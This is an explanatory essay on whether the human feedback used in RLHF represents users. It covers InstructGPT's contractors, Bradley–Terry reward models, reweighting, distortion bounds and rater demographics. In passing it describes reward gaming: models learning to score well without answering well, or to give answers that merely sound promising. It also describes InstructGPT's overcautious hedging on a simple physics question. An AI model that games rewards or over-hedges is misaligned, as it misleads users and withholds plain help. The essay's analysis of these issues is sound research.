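# Representativeness of the human feedback data used to align language models

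## How human feedback trains a model, and what representative means

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They then train it on human feedback, which includes answers that people write for it to imitate and people's judgments of the answers it produces. This training helps turn a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Human feedback data are representative when the people, requests and circumstances behind them resemble those the developer wants the data to stand for.

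The target population is the people whose judgments the feedback should represent. For most products, these are the users, people who use the model for their own purposes. But most of the feedback has come from contractors, whom developers pay, directly or through a data company or crowdwork platform, to write or judge answers. A smaller part comes from the developer's own staff, and a growing share comes from users. It matters whether contractors and staff can replace users, because users' conversations are often private and the law limits what a developer may do with them, while any developer with a budget can buy judgments.

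### From a judgment to a behaviour

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only the first kind of training, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which also had the further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

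The standard recipe for getting from the first behaviour to the second dates from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described in 2022. Lambert treats InstructGPT as the foundation of later recipes, which have more stages and use more data. It is still a good worked example because its developers recorded who wrote the prompts, who judged the answers and what instructions they were given. The developers of today's leading models publish no full account of their training.

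Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in three steps. In the first, contractors wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts (the requests people type into the model), and training made the model more likely to produce answers like these.

In the second step, the contractors ranked the model's answers to a prompt, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference comparison, a record that a person preferred one answer to another. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They fitted it so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher number.

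The third step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its original version, because the score only approximates human judgment and a model can learn to score well without answering well. The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

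In this last step the reward model scored about 256,000 answers to some 31,000 prompts, and the dataset contained no human labels. The reward model therefore applied the judgments of a few dozen people, including their habits, to answers that none of them ever saw. For example, InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, and the contractors may have done so too readily, which the reward model then learned to do as well.

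The whole procedure had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. As before, the people who had sent in the prompts did not judge the answers.

Developers can also train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization, dates from 2023. For each comparison, it raises the probability that the language model produces the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The adjustment is bigger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Lambert explains that the method still learns a hidden reward model. An answer's score is a constant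 times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since this training began. The method is simpler and cheaper than reinforcement learning, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, among others, adopted it. It changes little about representativeness because it uses the same comparisons.

### Who did what in InstructGPT

In the training data of Ouyang and colleagues, the prompts and the judgments came from different populations. Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, who typed them into a test page called the Playground. The answers and rankings came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

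| Step | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | Source of the answers or judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Contractors wrote the answers |
| Preference comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | Contractors ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The reward model scored the model's answers |

The demonstrations drew less on customers' prompts than the other data did. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so the team had contractors write some to get started, then made more prompts by combining one instruction with different sets of worked examples. The contractors' prompts were much longer than the customers', averaging 437 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 153, and the answers contractors wrote to them were shorter, averaging 38 tokens against 88. The worked examples included in the prompts probably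 explain much of the difference.

The contractors had to infer what customers wanted from their prompts and skip any that were too unclear. They could not see where the answers would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may interpret a prompt differently than its writer intended.

OpenAI's staff produced little of the data directly, but they influenced nearly all of it. They wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose the contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and staff compared the results with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Someone who often disagreed with the researchers was therefore unlikely to get the job. This is selection bias, a difference between the sample and the target population that arises from how people enter or leave the sample, and here it was deliberate. The paper acknowledges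 this and counts the researchers, and through them OpenAI, among those whose preferences the model follows.

The customers were also not representative of users in general. OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, and it did not use prompts from customers' finished products. Some customers were businesses whose own users could have different interests. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

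### What contractors, staff and users supply

The work is still divided in a similar way, though more of the material now comes from users. Contractors supply volume and detail. InstructGPT's contractors rated the quality of every answer from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no fields on matters such as invented facts and harmful advice. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, still buys such work. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published documents, reproduces a passage from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to that passage, workers from data platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

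Staff mostly supply the standard: the guidelines, the screening test, the ruling on a difficult case. They also write and judge some answers themselves.

Users supply prompts by using the product. They can also give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and they leave implicit feedback, which a developer infers from actions such as rephrasing a question or accepting suggested code. In *Preference Data*, the web version of a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers. Their content was so similar that he uses them to show how noisy such data can be. Some applications train on these choices, he writes, and others use them only to compare models, so the buttons are weak evidence that a developer trains on the choices. A thumbs-up also comes without a reason, but users know what they wanted, while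 a contractor has to work it out from the prompt.

### Four ways to match or miss

"Representative" can refer to several parts of a dataset's sample composition, meaning which people, prompts and situations it contains and in what shares. A dataset can do well on one part and badly on another.

The prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data represented its customers' requests fairly well, since four in five came from those customers. About 57% of the customers' requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were the classification and question-answering tasks that fill academic datasets. When Ouyang and colleagues instead trained versions of GPT-3 on two large academic collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts over those models' answers in 78 to 79% of cases. InstructGPT had the advantage of training on preference comparisons,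 which those models lacked, but a model trained only on demonstrations also did slightly better than they did.

Even with real prompts, the forty contractors who judged the responses were not a cross-section of the public, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so those labels cannot show which prompts people disagree on, let alone which people disagree.

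The contractor's situation can also differ from the user's. A contractor judges an answer as a paid task, while a user has a need and lives with the result. Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks a model for an email to her landlord. The developer shows the request and two drafts to a contractor of the same age and income, in the same city, who also rents. The contractor picks the firm, thorough letter that cites the law. The tenant would have picked the friendly two-line note, because she is behind on the rent and needs the landlord's goodwill. The choice is wrong for her even though the contractor saw her actual request and has a similar background. If the guidelines also told the contractor to reward thoroughness, the developer could not tell from the recorded choice alone whether the missing context or the guidelines caused the error.

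The fourth part is the guidelines, because a rater may give a personal opinion or apply the developer's rules. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages, even if their own opinion of the answers hadn't changed.

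How much the choice of raters matters depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about facts, including moral and social ones, or have authority of their own, as representatives of the broader population, to decide what the model should do. A demographically balanced sample adds little in the first role, where anyone who applies the guidelines faithfully is a good rater, but it is central to the third. Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a role for each. This seems right, since judging whether a sum is correct and judging whether a joke is offensive call for different panels.

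### Where human judgments still enter

As of 2026, human feedback is only part of the training signal. For mathematics, code and other tasks whose results can be checked, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, so no human preferences are needed. The training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relies heavily on such tasks, though its last stage combines them with reward models for general preferences.

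When a request has no checkable result, another language model often judges the answers. It may compare two answers using a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, or grade an answer against a rubric, a checklist for that prompt. Much of the appeal is the low price. Lambert estimates that a human preference comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent.

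According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems, while people still write prompts, set difficult tasks and establish the correct answers for evaluations. Academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones for preference comparisons, but the leading companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also notes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

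His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but more biased. He is plausibly right about the noise, but human data have little bias only if the developer asked the right people under the right conditions. AI judges have the same problem, because someone decides what goes into the constitution or rubric, and the judge has usually been trained on earlier feedback.

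Whether paid judgments can stand in for users' judgments depends on several open questions. Lambert asks whether judgments that people make at work carry over to the users of the finished model, whether crowdworkers (contractors hired through online platforms) follow their instructions or their own values, and how few people can suitably represent a population. It is also unclear how often contractors, staff and users disagree about the same answers, on which kinds of prompt, and whether the disagreement persists through training and affects the model's behaviour. Users' own feedback needs the same scrutiny, because a thumbs-up button records the opinions of only those who press it. A developer that isn't allowed to read its users' conversations needs some other way to find out what those users would have chosen.

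## Theory: when one group's judgments can stand in for another's

Contractors' judgments can stand in for users' judgments if training on either produces the same model. The two groups can disagree about some things, and how much they can disagree depends on how the reward model combines many people's choices into one score.

### One score from many people

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and assumes that the chance of a person choosing answer x over answer y depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

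P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

This is a logistic curve. Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 4 is chosen 98% of the time. Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two answers, x's fitted reward minus y's is the natural logarithm of the ratio of x's share of the choices to y's share.

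The formula has no term for the person choosing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method therefore treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. If x wins 60% of the choices, the gap between x and y is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards x or six people in ten are sure of x and the other four are sure of y.

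Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, x and y. Group A prefers x 70% of the time, and group B prefers it 20% of the time. If the raters are 80% A and 20% B, x wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of their comparisons. If the users are half A and half B, x would win only 45% of theirs. A reward model trained on the raters' comparisons therefore scores x above y, even though the users would prefer y 55% of the time.

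Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. The penalty that keeps the language model near its starting version is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's mix of answers has moved. In the known solution, which Halpern and colleagues give, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty's weight, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives x and y equally often and the weight is 0.1. Dividing the gap of 0.41 by the weight gives an exponent of about 4.1, so the ideal trained model is about 58 times as likely to give x as y.

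| | Trained on the raters | Trained on the users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 80% | 50% |
| Comparisons that x wins | 60% | 45% |
| Reward of x minus reward of y | +0.41 | −0.20 |
| x among the trained model's answers | 98% | 12% |

At a weight of 1, the model would give x 60% of the time, matching the raters' share, and smaller weights would make it favour x even more. That helps when one answer is correct and most raters recognize it, but on a matter of taste it nearly eliminates the minority's answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and proposes a different penalty that makes the model give each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In tests on two models, the method improved agreement with human preferences by 29 to 41% on the paper's measure. In the example, it would keep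 x at 60%, which preserves much more of the minority's answer but still reflects the raters' preferences instead of the target population's.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers discard the raters' disagreement even earlier, by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A 60–40 split in favor of x is then recorded only as a preference for x.

The original error is the product of two differences. Group A's share is 30 percentage points higher among the raters than among the users, and A prefers x 50 points more often than B does, so the error in x's share is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 points. If either difference is zero, there is no error. A contractor workforce can therefore differ from the users in age, country and income without causing an error on prompts where those traits don't affect the choice. An error also does not always reverse the ranking. In the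 example, x wins whenever A makes up more than 60% of the sample, so raters who were 55% A would have put y ahead, as the users would. If both groups preferred x, any mixture of them would too.

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help. A million raters who are 80% A would put x ahead almost every time. Enlarging a random sample of users does help, because a sample of 100 would put x ahead by chance about one time in seven, and a larger sample would do so less often.

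### Reweighting the raters

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can weight the raters, as opinion pollsters weight respondents. Each rater's weight is their group's share among users divided by its share among raters, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training objective by its rater's weight. Each group then counts for half the total, x wins 45% of the weighted comparisons, and the reward gap has the right sign.

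Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now account for much of the result. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 raters in the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000/156.25 = 64. The loss is mild, since the reweighted panel is roughly as informative as 64 people drawn at random from the users. If B made up only 2 of the 100 raters, each of the two would get a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 8.

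The relevant sample size is the number of people, because a thousand comparisons from one person still reflect only that person's taste. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so a group that made up 5% of them would have had two members. However the developer weighted them, those two people's judgments would have represented all the users in that group.

Reweighting also depends on having recorded the trait that matters. Suppose A and B are beginners and experts, and the developer knows only the raters' ages. If experts are equally rare at every age, weighting by age leaves A at 80% of the raters and x at 60%, and still reduces the effective sample. Datasets such as PRISM, which link ratings to raters' traits, allow more kinds of weighting, but only on the traits they record.

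Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Weighting can also fail when the members of B in the sample differ from the rest of B. People who take paid rating work may differ from those who never would, and users who leave their chats open to training may differ from those who opt out. Weighting B up then gives more influence to people who don't represent B as a whole.

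The remaining failure comes from differences in situation. The contractor who picked the wrong letter for the tenant had a background similar to the tenant's, so the two would get the same weight and the mistake would remain. Weighting people differently can't correct for what they didn't know or didn't have at stake. *RLHS* (2025) examines one case of this, feedback that people give before they know how an answer turned out for them. Such feedback depends on a prediction that the model can influence, so training may reward answers that merely sound promising. The paper proposes simulating the outcome and having the evaluator judge with hindsight. Recruiting real users instead of contractors would not solve the problem, because users who rate an answer immediately don't know the outcome either.

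### When there are more than two answers

Raters see only a few of the countless possible answers to most prompts, so the rewards depend on which answers the developer chose to compare. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to another drawn at random from those under comparison. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer that won more often must have a higher reward.

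*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how fragile this ranking can be. Two kinds of user are equally common. One assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three answers, P, Q and R, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. Q has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for P and 4 for R. Training ranks Q above P when R makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, but ranks P above Q when R makes up 4%. The users are the same in both cases, and no amount of data removes the difference.

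The team found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" at the top, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. The survey did not ask for pairwise comparisons, so the team used a choice model to calculate these results from the preferences people reported.

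Near-copies of answers cause the same kind of problem. A language model may word one answer in twenty ways and another in two, and the rewards can change with the number of versions. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction similar to the one for raters. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so answers with many near-copies count for less. The developer must still decide which answers count as similar.

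In practice, a reward model can't score each answer independently, because it has to judge new answers using what it learned from old ones. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about simple reward models, which add up weighted features of an answer. It shows that the fitted model can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other, because other comparisons dominate the fit. The theorem doesn't estimate how common such cases are. But it does mean that even if contractors and users agree on every recorded pair, this doesn't prove that the model will treat new answers as users would.

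### What a representative sample still leaves out

Even if the raters are a perfect sample of the users, the developer must decide what the single score should represent when people differ. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should be the average of everyone's rewards. Comparisons determine only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 10 to all of one person's rewards would not change any of their choices. But it could reverse the ranking produced by a rule such as "maximize the reward of the worst-off user". Only weighted sums produce rankings that are unaffected by such arbitrary shifts, and the plain average weights everyone equally. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also defends the average, arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms.

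The Bradley–Terry model infers a larger reward gap between two responses when a user chooses between them more consistently. It therefore can't distinguish a user who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly from one who hardly cares. As a result, an average of users' rewards gives the careless user less weight than a careful user who cares just as much.

Standard training does not learn this average anyway. Suppose 85 of 100 users choose x over y 60% of the time, and the other 15 choose x only 2% of the time. x wins 51.3% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. But the 15 dislike x so strongly that the average of the individual reward gaps is −0.24, which favours y. In another population, everyone chooses x 51.3% of the time, and the average gap is +0.05. If each person gives one anonymous comparison, the two datasets look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that with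 at least two answers and two kinds of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

It helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. With two comparisons from each person, the developer can estimate how widely people differ and partly correct direct preference optimization, the method that skips the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report stronger results for some simple models, in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. Both methods can use a persistent code instead of a name to link each person's answers, so a developer that removes such codes to protect privacy loses useful information.

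If every type of user judges every pair of responses, a developer can train the best single model directly, using an objective that draws only on the pairs where all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no such objective can use the other pairs. To use all the data, the developer has to train individualized reward models, which take more computing power to train and more space to store.

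Goals other than the average are also defensible. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. One comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a public that is indifferent between two answers from one that is strongly and evenly divided.

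### How much users can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility users can lose through an alignment method. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best achievable model to that of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the achievable average utility. Each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry curve, with a parameter β that sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The raters are random draws from the same population whose utility is averaged, so distortion is what users can lose even when the sample is perfect.

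Some loss is unavoidable. In the example used to prove this, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so nobody can pick out the special answer from the data, even though it has by far the highest average utility. When each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). Without a KL penalty, RLHF ranks answers by Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of this bound.

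| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more reliably because their choices then give less information about how strong their preferences are. If someone slightly prefers x, occasionally picking y reveals that the preference is weak. A perfectly reliable chooser would pick x every time, whether the preference was weak or strong.

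When there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting version, RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c. Most users love c, get a little from a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority cares only for b. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c. Because of the minority's votes, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b earns a higher reward than a. The starting model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from changing that. RLHF therefore has to choose between a and b, and it picks b, even though almost everyone gets nothing from it.

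The example needs a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the starting model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. In a typical setting, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is a limit on the logarithm of how many times more common any answer can be in one source than in the other. If no answer is more than 100 times as common, for example, B is about 4.6. When the compared answers come from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee.

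This result is the best theoretical argument that RLHF makes models fairly useful on average, even though it is designed as if all users were alike. InstructGPT probably came close to the favourable condition, since its contractors mostly ranked answers from the models in training. A developer that buys comparisons of another model's answers is further from that condition. The result covers only the average over everyone, and a model can do well on average while serving a small group badly.

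Gölz and colleagues also study Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each answer a single score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would, on average, beat in a vote. Its distortion is exactly the lowest possible, regardless of how the developer chose the answers to compare.

The newest result, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), goes further for small groups. It starts from the fact that assistants with user accounts can know something about a user from settings or saved memories, and can answer different people differently. Its algorithm achieves the best worst-case distortion for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap, with only one comparison per person. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with comparisons simulated from the ratings, the worst-served group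 had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The developer must know who belongs to which group, both in training and in use. The error for each group depends on how many of its members are in the training sample. The sample must again come from the population that will use the model, so a developer that trains on contractors gets these guarantees for people like its contractors. For a different user population, it needs the weights from the earlier example and the assumptions behind them.

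### What the judgments are for

All of this treats the users' preferences as the target, but the target could be something else. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and holding authority. A sample of raters has to meet a different test in each role.

A rater who extends the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. Coyne places InstructGPT's raters in this category. InstructGPT's screening test is sound for this purpose, though it would make an opinion poll invalid. Suppose the designers in the earlier example want x, perhaps because y breaks a safety rule. Group A's members are then the better raters, and reweighting the raters to match the users would cut x from 98% of the output to 12%. Trained contractors may be the right people for this job, and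 they don't need to be a representative sample.

However, Coyne notes that designers may themselves prefer to follow someone else's preferences, such as the community's. For example, a company may want its assistant to please its customers. Its contractors must then predict what customers would choose, and their agreement with staff is useful only to the extent that staff predict customers well. Much of the work on ordinary helpfulness is plausibly of this kind, so developers can't dismiss the question of representativeness just by declaring that raters work for them.

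Raters who judge matters of fact need relevant knowledge. If nine people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Shared errors do not cancel out, which is a reason to vary the panel but not to match its makeup to that of the users. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss. If a reply about a medicine could endanger people with kidney disease, the panel needs someone who knows about kidney disease, even if few users do.

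Evidence about what a community thinks is different, because disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. The default is a proportional sample, and the record should keep the split between opinions instead of reducing it to a majority vote. Filtering raters by how well they agree with one another or with staff would remove that disagreement. The arithmetic of groups A and B applies most directly to this kind of evidence.

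Authority has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that raters can have it only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, something like a small legislature, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A workforce that the developer hires, instructs and can dismiss for disagreeing does not qualify. Reweighting may correctly estimate what absent people would have chosen, but it doesn't give them a say. The relevant population may also include people who never use the model, since its political answers can affect them.

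Coyne matches roles to tasks as follows.

| Question for the raters | Coyne's recommended role | What the sample needs |
|---|---|---|
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence about customers | People who know what the designers want |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? | Evidence about community standards | A cross-section of the community |
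| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative panel |

The tone example is debatable. Coyne bases it partly on the designers' property rights, which may determine who is entitled to choose the tone, but not which tone users find helpful. If a company wants a tone its customers find helpful, its contractors' tastes are a poor guide when they differ from the customers' tastes.

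In practice the roles often get mixed up. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. One contractor could apply company policy, another a personal opinion, and another a guess about what most people think. The labels would then be hard to use as evidence of any one of these, and weighting the contractors by age or country would not reveal which standard each had used. Coyne also warns that a developer could describe its raters as independent judges or representatives of the public while selecting and correcting them to match its own views. The raters would then seem responsible for the model's behaviour, although the developer had kept most of the control.

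## Records of who gives feedback and who uses the models

The error in the example with groups A and B depended partly on how much the raters' make-up differed from the users'. Published records can help measure that difference.

Records of raters are sparse. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Only nine documented their raters well, for example with a demographic breakdown, and most did not document them at all. The review's main search ended in February 2023, but much of the public evidence about contractors still comes from papers of that period.

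### The contractors

Besides testing whether candidates agreed with staff, OpenAI screened them for InstructGPT by having them answer delicate prompts. Staff graded the answers from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. Candidates also said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire people by demographic group, so they used this question to assemble a team that could recognize offensive material across many areas. The question was a weak substitute for hiring by group, because someone can feel able to spot an insult to a group without sharing that group's preferences.

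Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. More than half the team did not answer, so if there were exactly 40 contractors, the share under 35 could have been anywhere from 35% to 88%.

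*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback from 1,500 people, compares the raters of several earlier projects. It reports that 47% of InstructGPT's respondents were men, while the original paper reports 50%. The figures probably differ because one respondent did not state a gender and only PRISM counted that person, which changes the result by three points in such a small survey.

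The other groups of raters were quite different. Of the 28 people who rated answers for an Anthropic assistant in 2022, about four in five were between 25 and 44, and nobody was over 54. Anthropic also paid people to try to provoke harmful answers from its models, and of the 115 who gave demographic details, none reported being under 25. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used only UK residents whose first language was English as raters for its Sparrow chatbot, and 81% of them were white, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

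Kirk and colleagues describe the people who give this kind of feedback as overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. This description fits InstructGPT's and Sparrow's contractors poorly, and so few workforces are documented that it is hard to generalize about the rest.

*LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google chatbot, acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not fully reflect the chatbot's users and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. It suggests recruiting more broadly or using statistical estimation to address this. Because Google had removed identifying details from the data to protect privacy, it could not recognize volunteers who came back for another session, so the paper's demographic tables count them more than once.

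### A few people behind many comparisons

Most papers in the review by Kirk and colleagues used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. Twenty people gave 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, and five gave half of the feedback for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer the longer of two answers. Each person has a habit of their own: one picks the longer answer 30% of the time, another 70%. If m people each make n comparisons, the variance of the resulting estimate is

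s²/m + w/(m × n)

Here s is the standard deviation of people's habits, and w is the average variance of a person's individual choices around their own habit. More comparisons per person shrink only the w term, so the developer must add people to shrink the s term.

If the average habit is 50% and s is 20 percentage points, w is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Twenty people making 1,000 comparisons each then give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 points. A thousand people making one comparison each give a standard error of 1.6 points, from a twentieth as many comparisons. Even if the 20 people made a million comparisons each, the error would still be about 4.5 points.

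Unequal contributions make this worse. The effective sample size, discussed earlier for reweighting, can also be calculated here by using each person's share of the comparisons as the weight. If 20 people supply 80% of a dataset, its effective sample size can't exceed 31, however many others supply the rest. If five people supply half, the limit is 20. A dataset would approach these limits only if the heavy contributors did equal amounts of work and each of the others did very little.

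Small samples also miss small groups. These people were not drawn at random, but even a random sample of 20 would include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population about 36% of the time.

A much broader group of people wrote InstructGPT's prompts than ranked its answers. Customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the comparison training data, which implies about 5,000 customers, and OpenAI capped each account at 200 prompts. There were about 40 contractors, so each would have ranked answers to about 830 prompts on average.

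Ouyang and colleagues kept the team of raters small because they wanted close communication with people who did the task full-time. This arrangement works better when raters are applying the designers' standard than when they are meant to show what users like.

When a few raters produce much of the feedback, the demographic tables are also less informative, because they count each person once. Men could produce most of the comparisons even on a team that is half women. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous rater code to every item of feedback, which would let other researchers measure how much each rater contributed.

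### Staff and volunteers

Researchers often supply part of the data themselves. In at least 13 of the papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed, the authors themselves did tasks such as writing example prompts, drafting principles for a model or judging its answers. In one, two of the authors provided the feedback and two others did the human evaluation.

In a much larger effort in 2023, more than 5,000 employees of Databricks, a data and AI software company, wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers. The company published them and used them to train a model called Dolly. Employees wrote about three each on average, so a few people need not have dominated the data. But they all worked for the same company, and they made up requests for the exercise instead of bringing problems they needed to solve.

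*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and assistant replies, and rated and ranked the replies. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

English and Spanish dominate the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset because the project began among English-speaking machine-learning enthusiasts and was publicized by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. Writing opening prompts was so popular with the volunteers that the organizers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contain only an opening prompt.

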